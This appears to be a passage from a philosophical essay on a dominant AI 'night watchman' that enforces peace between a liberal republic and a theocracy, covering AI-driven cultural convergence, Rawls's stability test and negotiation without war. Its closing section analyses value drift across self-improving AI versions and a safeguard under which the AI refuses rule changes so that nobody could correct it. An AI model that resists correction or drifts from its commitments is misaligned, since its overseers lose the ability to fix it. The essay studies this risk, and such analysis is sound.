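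They could also protect a country's borders without granting its rulers the privileges Pogge describes. The enforcer might stop an invasion of an oil-rich dictatorship but treat the dictator's oil contracts and loans as void. A watchman that enforced property rights and contracts regardless of how the seller got the goods would instead give the dictator a more reliable income than any ruler has today. The theocracy is a harder case, because its rulers consult their people and many citizens accept them. Refusing to recognise the rulers' contracts would hurt Samira's neighbours as much as the clerics, and the wrong it would penalise falls short of tyranny.

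### Believers who ask their AIs to keep them faithful

In the past, even a dissident with no hope of changing the government could expect later generations to believe something different. In July 2026, readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* argued about whether AI would end this change between generations. The scenario's epilogue gives everyone on Earth a claim to part of space, and one reader objected to handing large regions to religious fundamentalists.

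A defender of the scenario replied that its rules might add exit rights to the bans on slavery and torture. People used to fight wars over religion, and agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than most other deals. The alternative would be an all-out struggle over whose beliefs fill the universe, and the winner might be no better. The defender would also be surprised if settlers kept exactly the same beliefs for more than a couple of thousand years.

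Another participant, Wei Dai, asked what would stop people from telling an obedient AI to "keep me faithful" to their religion to prove their loyalty. The defender thought this would be rare, because it required someone to both hold orthodox beliefs and think strategically about advanced AI. Wei Dai answered that it required no strategy, because someone among billions of believers would try it and others would copy them to avoid seeming less devout. The first reader agreed that this kind of lock-in would be the default, and cited Afghanistan as a case against "live and let live", because the American withdrawal was terrible for women there.

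Wei Dai's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. Religions have changed because believers travelled, married outsiders, reread old texts and had doubts that nobody answered well. An AI that answered each doubt as it arose would interfere with this process, so past religious change is poor evidence of how beliefs would change in a society that uses one. It is uncertain how many people would ask for such an AI, and whether it could keep a determined sceptic faithful. A village of believers who chose to adopt it would also be exercising a freedom that liberals normally defend.

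The defender suggested a global rule against people making permanent commitments without some awareness of what they are giving up. That could work for adults, since the enforcer would only need to make sure that they had heard the alternatives and could later cancel the instruction. Nobody in the exchange discussed children, who would make no such commitment themselves. If Samira lost custody, for example, her former husband could give their six-year-old daughter an AI tutor with instructions to keep her faithful, without the girl having agreed to anything.

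Liberal states often let parents raise their children in their faith. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But Amish parents' control is limited, because they get tired and a child can talk privately to a doubting uncle. An AI tutor that was always present would not have these limits, and could detect a child's doubts before she recognized them herself.

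The enforcer could require a parent's instructions to a tutor to lapse when the child turned sixteen, or require every tutor to answer a child's direct questions truthfully at any age. The clerics would call either rule an attack on their religion, and the second would also require the enforcer to decide what is true about God. The enforcer could avoid that by requiring the tutor only to report accurately what other people believe and why. The age limit would be easier to enforce, but it might do little for someone whose tutor had spent ten years steering her away from every serious doubt. At sixteen she might sincerely not want to leave, even if she had a passport, a travel grant and a mother waiting abroad.

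## Loss of cultural variety without coercion

Suppose the enforcer keeps its promises for sixty years, stopping every invasion and never interfering with the theocracy's family law. By then, the clerics preach to only a few old people. The old people's grandchildren take advice from the same AI assistant as children in the republic and want much the same lives, and many have moved abroad. Nobody banned the old way of life or punished anyone for following it.

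Nothing in this story breaks a rule against aggression or violates a short list of basic rights, but the outcome would defeat much of the purpose of leaving societies alone. It would also remove the variety that Bostrom thought might keep a singleton from going bad.

### How societies could grow alike

The most direct cause would be a shared AI assistant. People tell an assistant what they care about, and it fills in the rest with the same defaults for everyone. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found an example on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Programs that use random numbers often need a starting value, and programmers usually consider the choice unimportant. Many already picked 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, but the habit spread much faster after ChatGPT came out. By May 2026, 91.9 percent of the submissions that set a starting value used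 42.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who use an assistant repeatedly. They converge on one norm or keep their own, depending on whether they share an assistant or each have a personalised one, and whether the assistant learns from what they write.

The loss also depends on what pulls people back toward their tradition, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a shared assistant closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the theocracy's style and its own each year. After twenty years, about 12 percent of the gap (0.9²⁰) is left. If scripture and schools pull people back toward the traditional style three times as strongly, the gap settles at three quarters of its original size. But if people are pulled back only toward what their neighbours currently do, the local norm drifts too, and the gap closes as fast as it would with no pull back. To stay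 distinct, a tradition therefore needs some source, such as scripture, that the assistant doesn't change.

Training data could push every assistant in a similar direction, because most of it comes from a few languages, above all English. *From remembering to shaping* (2026), a study of people designing heritage objects together in virtual reality, argues that a model trained on pooled global data will underrepresent local forms. It also describes a feedback loop in which AI output becomes training material for later models. Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that a model that always appeals to rights, inclusion and tolerance may be expressing cosmopolitan liberalism, because its training text, its safety training or the people who rated its answers favoured that outlook. Users who found this outlook in every assistant could mistake it for neutral common sense.

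A society can also import customs along with technology. Since the enforcer limits everyone's AI, the theocracy would probably run its hospitals on systems from the leading country. Suppose the software has room for only one next of kin, but by custom an aunt and a grandfather decide together on a patient's care. Staff will enter one name, and after some years only one relative will come. Customs can change this way even if the leading country never uses the power that such dependence gives it over the theocracy.

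Migration to richer societies could shrink a culture that its members still value. A mountain people of 40,000 that loses a net 1 percent of its members each year would fall to 20,000 in about 70 years. The exit right that would free Samira would also speed up this decline.

Finally, societies could reshape their institutions to suit the enforcer. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) describes how political pressure makes schools concentrate on test scores, until the goal of educating creative people drops out of the debate. An enforcer protecting a right to be heard would also look for things it could check. Suppose the elders in one village settle disputes by sitting together in silence until somebody gives way. To avoid trouble with the enforcer, they introduce speaking turns, minutes and votes. Villages everywhere have the same reason to do so, and their councils come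 to look alike although no rule requires these procedures. States have already copied one another without an enforcer. John Meyer and colleagues argued in 1997 that countries with very different economies and traditions had adopted similar constitutions and school systems.

### Experiments on AI and cultural convergence

Assistants can make cultures alike only if they give similar answers, people adopt those answers, and the effect lasts. There is good evidence for the first two conditions and very little for the third.

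Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the similarity between answers, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

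These scores exaggerate the problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2 percent of all pairs of answers did, under a setting meant to increase variety. Some convergence remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Still, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers included a river.

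Whose values the answers express matters at least as much as how similar they are. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to three models on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other AI models rated each of the 840 answers from 1 to 5 for individualism. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the countries' answers to the World Values Survey, and the gap for Nigeria was 1.85. The gaps were largest on arranged marriage and on women's careers after marriage. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points less individualist than its survey answers, perhaps because the models had learned an outdated stereotype.

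The size of these gaps is uncertain, because a survey answer about divorce and advice to an unhappy wife are hard to measure on the same scale, and the two AI raters agreed only moderately. Their direction is plausible, and Samira might welcome it. An assistant that tells a wife she may leave her husband both weakens a custom and helps a dissident.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) gives direct evidence that people adopt what an assistant offers. In the experiment, 60 Indians and 58 Americans each wrote four short pieces in English, and about half the participants had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. With the suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American pieces rose from 0.48 to 0.54, an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. The suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided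 American writing (0.22) more than they moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing (0.12). When the task was an email asking a manager for leave, a program could identify the writer's country 82.9 percent of the time without AI, but only 60 percent of the time with it. In an example about Diwali, an unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while a writer with AI described sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

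Only 24 Indian participants wrote without AI, and everyone wrote in English in a single session. The experiment measured what people wrote while using the tool, so it cannot show whether they wrote or celebrated Diwali differently afterward.

AI can also pull writers away from Western styles. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write to a supervisor in their own language. Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more apologies and other softening phrases than the American ones. A blunt AI draft cut the Japanese average by 3.70 such phrases per 100 words, and an apologetic draft raised the American average by 4.90. Drafts in the writer's own national style changed the averages by only 0.23 and 0.53. Participants kept most of each draft, so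 much of this difference reflects how far the draft was from what they would have written. Sakai and colleagues also chose strongly contrasting drafts, which probably made the effects larger than an ordinary assistant's. The emails written without AI are evidence against rapid convergence, since they show that Japanese and American office workers still write quite differently after decades of global business.

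What people hand over to the AI also matters. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, compared metaphors by native and non-native English writers. On their measure, a lower score means more varied metaphors.

| | Native English writers | Non-native English writers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI polishes the writer's own idea | 0.426 | 0.409 |
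| AI supplies ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |

The only clear drop in variety came when the AI supplied ideas. Burtch found something similar in 61,565 Kaggle submissions from 2019 to 2026. The wording of the code grew more alike, but he found no comparable trend in how contestants approached the problems. However, contestants have a strong incentive to beat one another with a different method, which someone asking how to raise a child does not have.

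Talking with an AI may affect people's values only briefly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, by Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), 200 American adults considered other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. They then favored personal goals over social ones more than people who had read a fixed AI text did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost vanished by the next task, and participants' values did not become detectably more alike at any point. These results are mildly reassuring, but they are weak evidence about the effects on a child who consults an assistant every day from the age of six.

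In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) identified 20 words in each language that an OpenAI model overuses and measured how often they appeared in published news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose by an average of 15.1 percent, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5 percent. The increase appeared in 26 of the 34 languages. But newspapers may have published more AI-written text, and a reporter who writes "emphasise" more often has not necessarily changed any belief.

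None of this research can show what happens to a whole culture over decades. The experiments estimate how far the assistant shifts people within minutes, but not how strongly other influences shift them back or whether the local norm itself is changing. The assistant's effect would be hard to isolate even in a thirty-year study, because schooling, television and migration would also change, and there might be no similar country without AI for comparison.

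### Forces that preserve variety

People often abandon a small language because they need a bigger one for jobs, medicine and courts, and translation removes this reason, which is one of the main ones. It may also help people think in their own terms. In the experiment by Dong and Yakura, 84 of the 228 non-native writers who had AI help worked with it in their own language. Their metaphors were the most varied, though this part of the study was exploratory and the differences were small. But translation brings in foreign films and sermons as easily as it sends local ones out, so it protects a language better than it protects its speakers' beliefs.

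Some communities have built their own tools. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech from volunteers to train Māori speech recognition, and kept control of the recordings. In the heritage study, a small add-on that adapted an image model to the local style of architecture let participants concentrate on their memories instead of correcting the model's mistakes. Such tools could help a community teach its language or restore a shrine, if some of its members still want to.

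Singapore's government also funds models for Southeast Asian languages, and Iceland's worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. National programmes can preserve differences between countries while reducing variety within them. If the theocracy's official model used only the capital's dialect and the clerics' reading of scripture, it might keep out the republic's culture but wipe out the mountain people's. Even a model in a minority's language may not serve that minority. Chinese institutions, for example, build Tibetan and Uyghur models to find dissent.

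People also differ in what they want to keep. When *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) asked people in several countries what mattered most in their culture, Europeans often mentioned famous buildings and fine art. Africans more often mentioned crafts, festivals and languages such as Igbo and Yoruba. If everyone took the same advice, a language would be easier to lose than a building like Cologne Cathedral, because it lasts only while parents speak it to their children.

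### When the loss is a wrong

Will Kymlicka, whom Ashcroft (2013) describes as the most influential theorist of multiculturalism in the English-speaking world, argues that people can have a claim to help in keeping their culture. According to Tremblay, in *The Canadian School of Thought*, Kymlicka uses "culture" to mean roughly a historical community with its own territory, language and fairly complete institutions. He argues that people need such a culture to make free choices, because it supplies their options and gives those options meaning. Their self-respect also depends on the respect that others show their group, and giving up one's own culture is very hard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds the premise that members of a majority get access to their own culture without effort while members of a minority don't, and concludes that equality entitles the minority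 to special protections.

Kymlicka wrote about minorities within liberal states, but his argument extends fairly well to the theocracy's believers, who are a majority at home and would be a minority in a single world market for AI. The republic's citizens would get assistants that understood their law and their jokes without explanation.

Kymlicka supports protecting a group from outside pressure, but not letting it restrict its own members' basic liberties. The clerics could therefore ask for help in building a religious assistant, but they couldn't forbid Samira's daughter to use a foreign one. Kymlicka also distinguishes a culture's existence from its character at any one time. Quebec turned away from the Catholic Church in the 1960s and remained a distinct French-speaking society. By that standard, the theocracy could become secular without losing its culture, though the clerics would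 say that religion was the only part of the culture that mattered.

Jeremy Waldron, in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, denies that people need one intact culture. He takes his picture of the modern self from the novelist Salman Rushdie, who celebrated cultural mixture. Someone of Irish descent can live in San Francisco, eat Chinese food and love Italian opera, and these choices are no less meaningful for coming from several cultures. Waldron thinks that artificially protecting a culture damages its ability to adapt. He also warns that communal loyalties can, in practice, be "ancient hatreds of one's neighbors".

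Waldron is right that a person can live well on a mixture of cultures, but people have to keep producing new material to mix. If everyone took the same blend from one assistant, the next generation would have less new material to combine. Individual incentives could make this worse. Dong and Yakura found that AI-supplied ideas generally raised the ratings of individual writers' work but made the metaphors less varied as a set. As with overfishing, each person's choice can be reasonable while the combined result leaves everyone worse off. That gives people a reason to act together, but it doesn't show that anyone has wronged them. Nor does anyone have a duty to stay in a dying tradition to keep it available to others.

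Rawls thought some loss was unavoidable. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that no society can include every way of life, and that even just institutions favour some over others. In his view, if a way of life cannot survive where everyone has equal basic liberties, its disappearance may be regrettable but is not an injustice.

Kymlicka and Rawls can both be right, because Kymlicka is asking about fair conditions and Rawls about results. In *Cultural Success*, Alan Patten distinguishes rights that aim at a culture's success from a right to the success itself. A right to success would entitle the clerics to followers, which no free society can promise. A right to fair conditions requires only that people don't leave a tradition because the alternatives had an unfair advantage.

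Members of the theocracy might give up the old ways for different reasons. A student reads widely, argues with his teachers and loses his faith, and nobody has wronged him or his teachers. A farmer's daughter stops speaking the mountain language because the only good medical assistant doesn't support it, which is unfair if someone could have added the language at a reasonable cost. A company adjusts its assistant to make users less devout because devout people buy less, which is manipulation and plainly wrong.

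The hardest case is an assistant whose defaults slightly influence millions of people without anyone intending it. At first, nobody may be to blame. Once the developer knows about the effect and could easily offer an alternative, its inaction becomes harder to excuse. The enforcer's builders would share the responsibility if their limits on AI had stopped the theocracy from making its own assistant.

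### What the remedies would ask of the enforcer

One remedy is to protect local media. France requires radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French. The theocracy could set similar quotas, and a minimal order could allow them. But the uncensored channel that would tell Samira how to leave would also carry foreign entertainment and advice. If the enforcer let the clerics block it, it would protect the culture partly by keeping dissidents ignorant. If it kept the channel open, the quota would affect only people who were content with local media. Subsidies for local films would avoid this choice, but poor societies would need someone else to pay for them.

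Local control of models would address the problem of common defaults more directly, but small groups would struggle to pay for it. If a good model cost $1 billion, a country of 40 million people would pay $25 each, while a people of 40,000 would pay $25,000 each. Adapting an existing model is much cheaper, but the adapted model may keep many of the original's defaults, and the original's developer has to allow the adaptation. The enforcer might therefore have to tax rich societies or compel companies to share their models, which would go beyond Rawls's limited duty of assistance. Sharing the strongest models widely would also make dangerous AI harder to limit, and the enforcer would have to inspect every local version.

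Limits on persuasion would be easiest to justify for deliberate manipulation, such as the company's campaign against devotion. They would miss the effect Rahman and colleagues measured, because those chatbots had instructions not to promote any value. Asking users whether they felt influenced would not help much, since participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far their values moved. To catch such effects, the enforcer would have to monitor conversations, measure how they changed people's values and decide which values to treat as the starting point. If it chose the theocracy's traditional beliefs, it would count Samira's doubts as damage.

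A more modest approach would have the enforcer correct only the pressures it creates itself. It could deal with every society in that society's own language, and offer suitable AI to societies that couldn't build their own because of the limits it imposed. It could also let the village elders keep their silence if they could show in some other way that people had a real hearing. Even this would go beyond keeping the peace, because the enforcer would have to judge whether silence in that village meant consent or fear, and that would require knowing the villagers far better than counting votes would.

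## Whether the order would last

The theocracy might obey the enforcer's rules because it thinks them fair, or because it has seen what happens to armies that break them. It would behave the same way in either case while the enforcer stayed strong. The dominant party, meaning the enforcer or the state that directs it, has nobody to fear, so if it leaves the theocracy alone, it must have some other reason, and the order will last only as long as that reason does.

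### Rawls's test

A *modus vivendi* is a settlement that each party keeps only while the balance of power and interests makes it worthwhile. Rawls's *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) illustrates this with a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Prudent negotiators draft terms that neither state would gain by breaking, and make sure that both know it. Each state would still pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions changed, so the peace depends partly on luck.

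A settlement has *stability for the right reasons* if the parties keep it because they accept its terms as just. Rawls tests for this by asking whether a party would still support the terms if it became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test. Both thought a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so whichever side won would have ended toleration. In an overlapping consensus, each party has its own moral grounds for the terms, and these don't weaken as the party gains power.

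Rawls later described a less obvious failure, in which citizens accept religious liberty and are completely secure under it, but are ready to resist the law if their own faith begins to lose members (p. 150). The theocracy's clerics might similarly welcome an order that protects their border, then turn against it when their grandchildren stop coming to prayers.

Under a dominant AI, neither the theocracy nor the republic could become dominant, so nobody could find out whether either would pass Rawls's test. The AI would face that test every day. Rawls also thought that a consensus could survive some members who accepted it only for convenience, provided they were a small minority and likely to remain one. Likewise, the motives of the weak societies would matter much less to the order's survival than the AI's, because only the AI could end it.

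### When restraint pays

A simple inequality shows what dominance changes. Let *V* be the value that a party places on toleration, *C* the cost of imposing its own way of life on another society, and *G* what it would gain by doing so. The party holds back if

*V* + *C* > *G*

The numbers below are invented, but they are all on the same scale.

| Who is deciding | *V* | *C* | *G* | *V* + *C* | Does restraint hold? |
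|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The republic, facing a theocracy of equal strength | 10 | 200 | 40 | 210 | Yes |
| A dominant state facing a society that cannot retaliate | 10 | 1 | 40 | 11 | No |
| The same state, with a 0.5 percent chance of losing a city worth 10,000 | 10 | 51 | 40 | 61 | Yes |
| A dominant state that wants little from others | 10 | 1 | 8 | 11 | Yes |
| A dominant state strongly committed to toleration | 60 | 1 | 40 | 61 | Yes |

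The republic cares no more about toleration than the dominant state in the second row does. It holds back because it would lose 200 in a war. Rawls's test amounts to setting *C* at zero and checking whether *V* is still greater than *G*. The state that might lose a city fails this test, since its *V* of 10 is less than its *G* of 40. It would probably attack once it had a reliable missile defence.

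Even a dominant state might lose something by imposing its will on others. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which lets its holder achieve its aims while losing almost nothing. A United States with an advantage that was decisive but not overwhelming might still leave China alone, because a confrontation would use up resources, sacrifice trade and perhaps put some American cities at risk. These losses and risks would help the order last longer, but a state that kept improving its technology could expect most of them to shrink.

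The gain from imposing also depends on what the dominant party wants. Rawls borrows from the French political thinker Raymond Aron the idea of "peace by satisfaction", in which no state seeks more territory, more resources, the spread of its institutions or the pride of ruling others (p. 47). A satisfied power has a low *G*. However, a liberal state that cared about Samira would want to spread at least some of its institutions, so a director with good motives could have more to gain from imposing than an indifferent one.

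In the inequality, toleration is one good to be traded against others, but Rawls does not think of it that way. A people that accepted his principles would not count the pleasure of ruling others as a gain. They might still be tempted to intervene to free someone, and moral reasons alone would have to outweigh that temptation, with no practical burden to discourage intervention.

### The Edict of Nantes

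The French government withdrew toleration from a religious minority after growing stronger. In 1598, after 36 years of religious wars, Henry IV issued the Edict of Nantes, which granted the Huguenots, the country's Calvinist minority, freedom of conscience, limited public worship, access to office, and special courts with judges of both faiths. He also let them keep garrisons in dozens of towns. He declared the edict perpetual and irrevocable.

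Louis XIII's army starved the Huguenot stronghold of La Rochelle into surrender in 1628. A peace settlement in 1629 took away the Huguenots' remaining fortresses but let them keep their religious rights. Louis XIV then narrowed those rights, and from 1681 his officials quartered soldiers in Huguenot homes to force conversions. In 1685 he revoked the Edict of Nantes, claiming that most Huguenots had become Catholics and no longer needed it. Roughly 200,000 people fled, although he had forbidden everyone except the pastors to leave.

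This is close to what Rawls's test predicts, but toleration lasted for 56 years after the Huguenots lost their fortresses in 1629. France spent much of that time at war with Catholic Spain, often alongside Protestant allies, and the Huguenots gave the crown little trouble. Louis ended toleration a year after a truce had left him unusually secure abroad. Restraint can therefore outlast the balance of power that produced it, as long as the stronger party has other priorities.

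The analogy is imperfect. The Huguenots lived scattered among Catholics under a Catholic king, whereas the theocracy has its own territory and government. Louis XIV was a party to the religious quarrel, but an AI built to follow a treaty might not be. Revoking the Edict of Nantes also hurt him, because skilled refugees went to work for his rivals. If a global enforcer turned on the theocracy, it would have no rivals to benefit, and the theocracy's people would have nowhere to flee. An AI could also hold to a bad decision forever, whereas a king dies and his successor may relent, as Louis XVI partly did in 1787.

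### Whether peoples learn to keep the peace

A settlement that begins as a modus vivendi need not stay one. Rawls describes a process of *moral learning* (p. 44). When peoples honour the rules for some time and each can see that the others intend to comply, they come to trust one another. They also notice that the rules benefit them, and eventually accept the rules as an ideal of conduct. Rawls presents this as a conjecture that history has to confirm.

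Rawls's main evidence is the *democratic peace*, the finding that established democracies hardly ever fight one another. He explains it by arguing that liberal peoples are satisfied, because they can buy what they lack and have no state religion to spread (pp. 46–47). He predicts that the peace will become more secure as democracies provide fair opportunities, a decent distribution of income, work for those who need it, basic health care and public financing of elections (pp. 49–50).

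This prediction is hard to test. Most of the studies Rawls relies on count a country as a democracy if it has regular elections with opposition parties, a parliament at least as powerful as the executive, and participation by a tenth of adults, which is far less than he asks for. When a democracy behaves badly, he expects to find that some supporting institution was failing, but in any real country at least one usually is.

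The finding that democracies rarely fight each other has held up well. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a research review from Stanford University, describes Kosuke Imai and James Lo's work on whether a hidden factor could explain the pattern instead. Such a factor would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. By this measure, the democratic peace is five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

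Scholars disagree more about the cause. In the same review, Erik Gartzke credits economic development and open financial markets. Christopher Layne studied four crises in which democracies nearly fought and found that leaders weighed interests and relative power, with little sign of a norm against fighting a fellow democracy. McDonald (2015), in *Great Powers, Hierarchy, and Endogenous Regimes*, argues that particular great-power settlements, not democratic institutions, produced the apparent peace among democracies since the First World War. If he is right, the precedent is encouraging for an enforcer because it shows that peace can come from above, but it is poor evidence that the societies below had learned to keep the peace themselves.

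Public opinion may be part of the explanation. In a standard experiment, respondents read about a country that is close to building nuclear weapons, and they are less willing to attack it if it is described as a democracy. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argued in 2025 that Americans who hear "democracy" imagine a mostly white country. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. None of the hundreds of free descriptions of the imagined country mentioned skin colour, and respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country. Kim (2026), in *Racialization of the democratic peace in foundational embedding models*, repeated Rathbun and colleagues' analysis of word associations with newer language models and agreed with them. Tomz and Weeks have the better evidence about war, because an association between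 words does not show that voters act on it.

A recent dispute between allies shows that it can be hard to tell whether governments keep the peace out of principle or self-interest. According to Rogan's *Trump’s Greenland deal is necessary protection against foreign threats* (2026), President Trump threatened to take Greenland from Denmark by force. The two governments then reached an agreement in September 2026. Chatham House's *Denmark’s Greenland deal with Trump is a victory for diplomacy over bullying* (2026) credits Denmark with rallying support, moving the dispute out of public view and addressing underlying American interests. Tabatabai and Drennan's *The Greenland Test* (2026) warns that the United States may find itself increasingly alone after coercing its allies. The democratic peace held in the sense that nobody fought. But foreign support helps only against a government that needs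 allies, and the director of a dominant AI might not need any.

The larger problem for a tolerant order is that the democratic peace covers only democracies. Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali found that democracies start conflicts with nondemocracies. John Owen's explanation, also in the Democracy Action Lab review, is that liberals trust states they see as liberal and regard illiberal ones as potential threats. *The Ideological Peace* reports four survey experiments in which people were also less willing to use force against countries that shared their left-wing or right-wing views. This research suggests that a liberal public in charge of an enforcer would find it harder to leave a theocracy alone than another republic.

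Rawls's argument depends on the peace extending to decent peoples, but Förster could test this on only three countries. David Altman and colleagues found in 2021 that having similar regimes is not enough to keep two states at peace, so two theocracies could not rely on their similarity to prevent war between them.

### Trust when war is impossible

Moral learning depends on each people seeing that the others intend to comply. An enforcer that made invasion impossible would remove much of the evidence of that intention.

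Suppose the republic thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the theocracy is peaceful. A peaceful theocracy would never attack, while an aggressive one would have a 30 percent chance of attacking in any given decade. Without an enforcer, five quiet decades would raise the republic's confidence that the theocracy is peaceful to about 86 percent, because an aggressive theocracy would have only a 17 percent chance of staying quiet for that long. With an enforcer, an aggressive theocracy would stay quiet too, so the republic's confidence would still be 50 percent after fifty years.

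The mechanisms usually thought to explain the democratic peace would also have little effect. Voters can't punish leaders for reckless wars if leaders can't start them, and a public threat isn't credible if everyone knows the enforcer will stop the army. These mechanisms could still restrain the state that directs the enforcer, if it remained a democracy and its voters cared what happened to the theocracy.

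Societies could learn to trust each other in matters the enforcer left alone. The theocracy might share a river fairly in a drought, repay a loan or return a fugitive when it could easily have refused. This is a reason to keep the list of enforced rules short, because a people has fewer chances to show good faith when the enforcer guarantees more of its promises.

Protection may also make trust less risky. France and West Germany built common institutions after 1945 while American forces protected both. Neither risked its survival by trusting the other, so either could cooperate first. But they also had similar constitutions and faced a common Soviet threat, and the republic and the theocracy would have neither.

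### Peace without a shared principle

Some philosophers think Rawls asks for more agreement than peace requires. John Gray argues in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) that human goods conflict and that there are many ways to live well, so people should not expect to agree on principles of justice. To live together, they need common institutions rather than common values. John Horton defends a similar view in *Realism, Liberal Moralism and a Political Theory of Modus Vivendi* (2010), but holds that the parties need not act from self-interest alone and may accept a settlement out of prudence, principle, habit or a mixture of these. David McCabe, in *Modus Vivendi Liberalism* (2010), doubts that liberals can justify their state to every citizen as the ideal one, and defends it as a compromise that people with different ideals can each have reason to accept.

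A modus vivendi can also last much longer than Rawls's treaty example suggests. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 fixed the rights of Catholics and Protestants in most of the Holy Roman Empire according to what each had held in 1624. Few of the signatories thought the other side's faith deserved respect, but the religious settlement largely held until the Empire dissolved in 1806. By then, many people had grown up under it and did not want to reopen the dispute.

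These arguments work well for relations between the republic and the theocracy. The two could despise each other's laws for centuries without endangering the order, and asking them to agree on a theory of justice first might only give them something else to fight about. But Gray thinks a legitimate regime today needs the rule of law, effective representative institutions, a government that citizens can remove without violence, the means to meet basic needs, and protection for minorities. A theocracy whose people could not remove the clerics would not meet this standard.

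The arguments are much weaker for relations between these societies and the dominant party. Westphalia lasted partly because neither faith could expect to win another war, whereas a dominant party could expect to win any war it started. Horton also requires that the parties find a settlement acceptable, which excludes terms that one side imposes. Habit and prudence might hold back a dominant state for decades, as they may have held back the French crown after 1629. But if it wanted badly enough to change the theocracy, only a commitment to toleration would stop it. It is therefore mainly the dominant party that must support the order for the right reasons.

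### What replaces war in a negotiation

A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* pointed out that a ban on war changes what negotiators can fall back on if talks fail. This can substantially change the outcome of a dispute, such as one over land.

Suppose the republic and the theocracy dispute a province worth 100 to each. Each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won, and the republic would have a 60 percent chance of winning. If talks fail, the republic can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from fighting, and the theocracy 40 − 20 = 20. Each would prefer a deal that gives it at least that much. If they split the remaining 40 of the province's value equally, the republic gets 60 and the theocracy 40.

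Now suppose that an enforcer bans war and lets whoever holds the province keep it. If the theocracy holds it, failed talks leave the theocracy with 100 and the republic with nothing. The theocracy has no reason to give up any part of the province unless the republic pays the full value of that part.

Mining rights on an asteroid that nobody owns are a harder case, because the enforcer's designers would largely decide who benefits when they chose the rule, even if they meant only to keep the peace. If neither society may mine without the other's consent, both get nothing when talks fail, so they might split the rights equally even if the republic has ten times as many people. If the first to arrive may keep the asteroid, the society with faster rockets gets it.

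Powerful states would see this in advance. The commenter points out that a major power may object to any version of the watchman that leaves it worse off than it expects to be without one. Avoiding war might matter enough to make a compromise possible, but designers would then have to start by settling many difficult questions that the post's author had hoped to leave to later generations with better advice.

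The ban could also make the order last longer than its founders intended. The post presents the watchman as a transition, after which countries might agree to form a world government. But the theocracy may be content with its frozen borders and guaranteed security, which it would keep if talks failed. It would then have little reason to agree to a change, and the temporary arrangement could become permanent because nobody can put pressure on the countries that benefit from it.

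### Three ways the order could fail

The enforcer's values might drift. A night watchman that raises the ceiling on other AIs has to keep improving itself, so it would pass its values through many versions. If each new version had a 99 percent chance of preserving the commitment to toleration, the chance that the commitment survived 100 versions would be about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰). Older versions could check newer ones and reject those whose values had changed, but they would be judging systems more capable than themselves. Drift might also go unnoticed for a long time, since a version that no longer valued toleration could leave the theocracy alone until it had something to gain from interfering.

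The people directing the enforcer might change their minds. A new leader could find the theocracy's laws intolerable, or want its minerals. Like Patell and Guest, Delaney has little faith in promises that the United States might make before it gains a decisive advantage. The country might do better to train the AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a new AI without that safeguard. Delaney doubts that the United States would want to limit itself so strictly. A commenter on the night-watchman post similarly argued that states could already make much stronger commitments than they do, and may hold back because they don't know what they want to commit to.

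If the AI obeyed every new leader, any of them could end toleration. Delaney's safeguard, under which the AI refuses to let leaders change its rules, would protect the theocracy from them, but nobody could correct the AI if its values drifted. Designers could require many parties to agree to a change, and the amendment rules would then matter as much as the original commitment.

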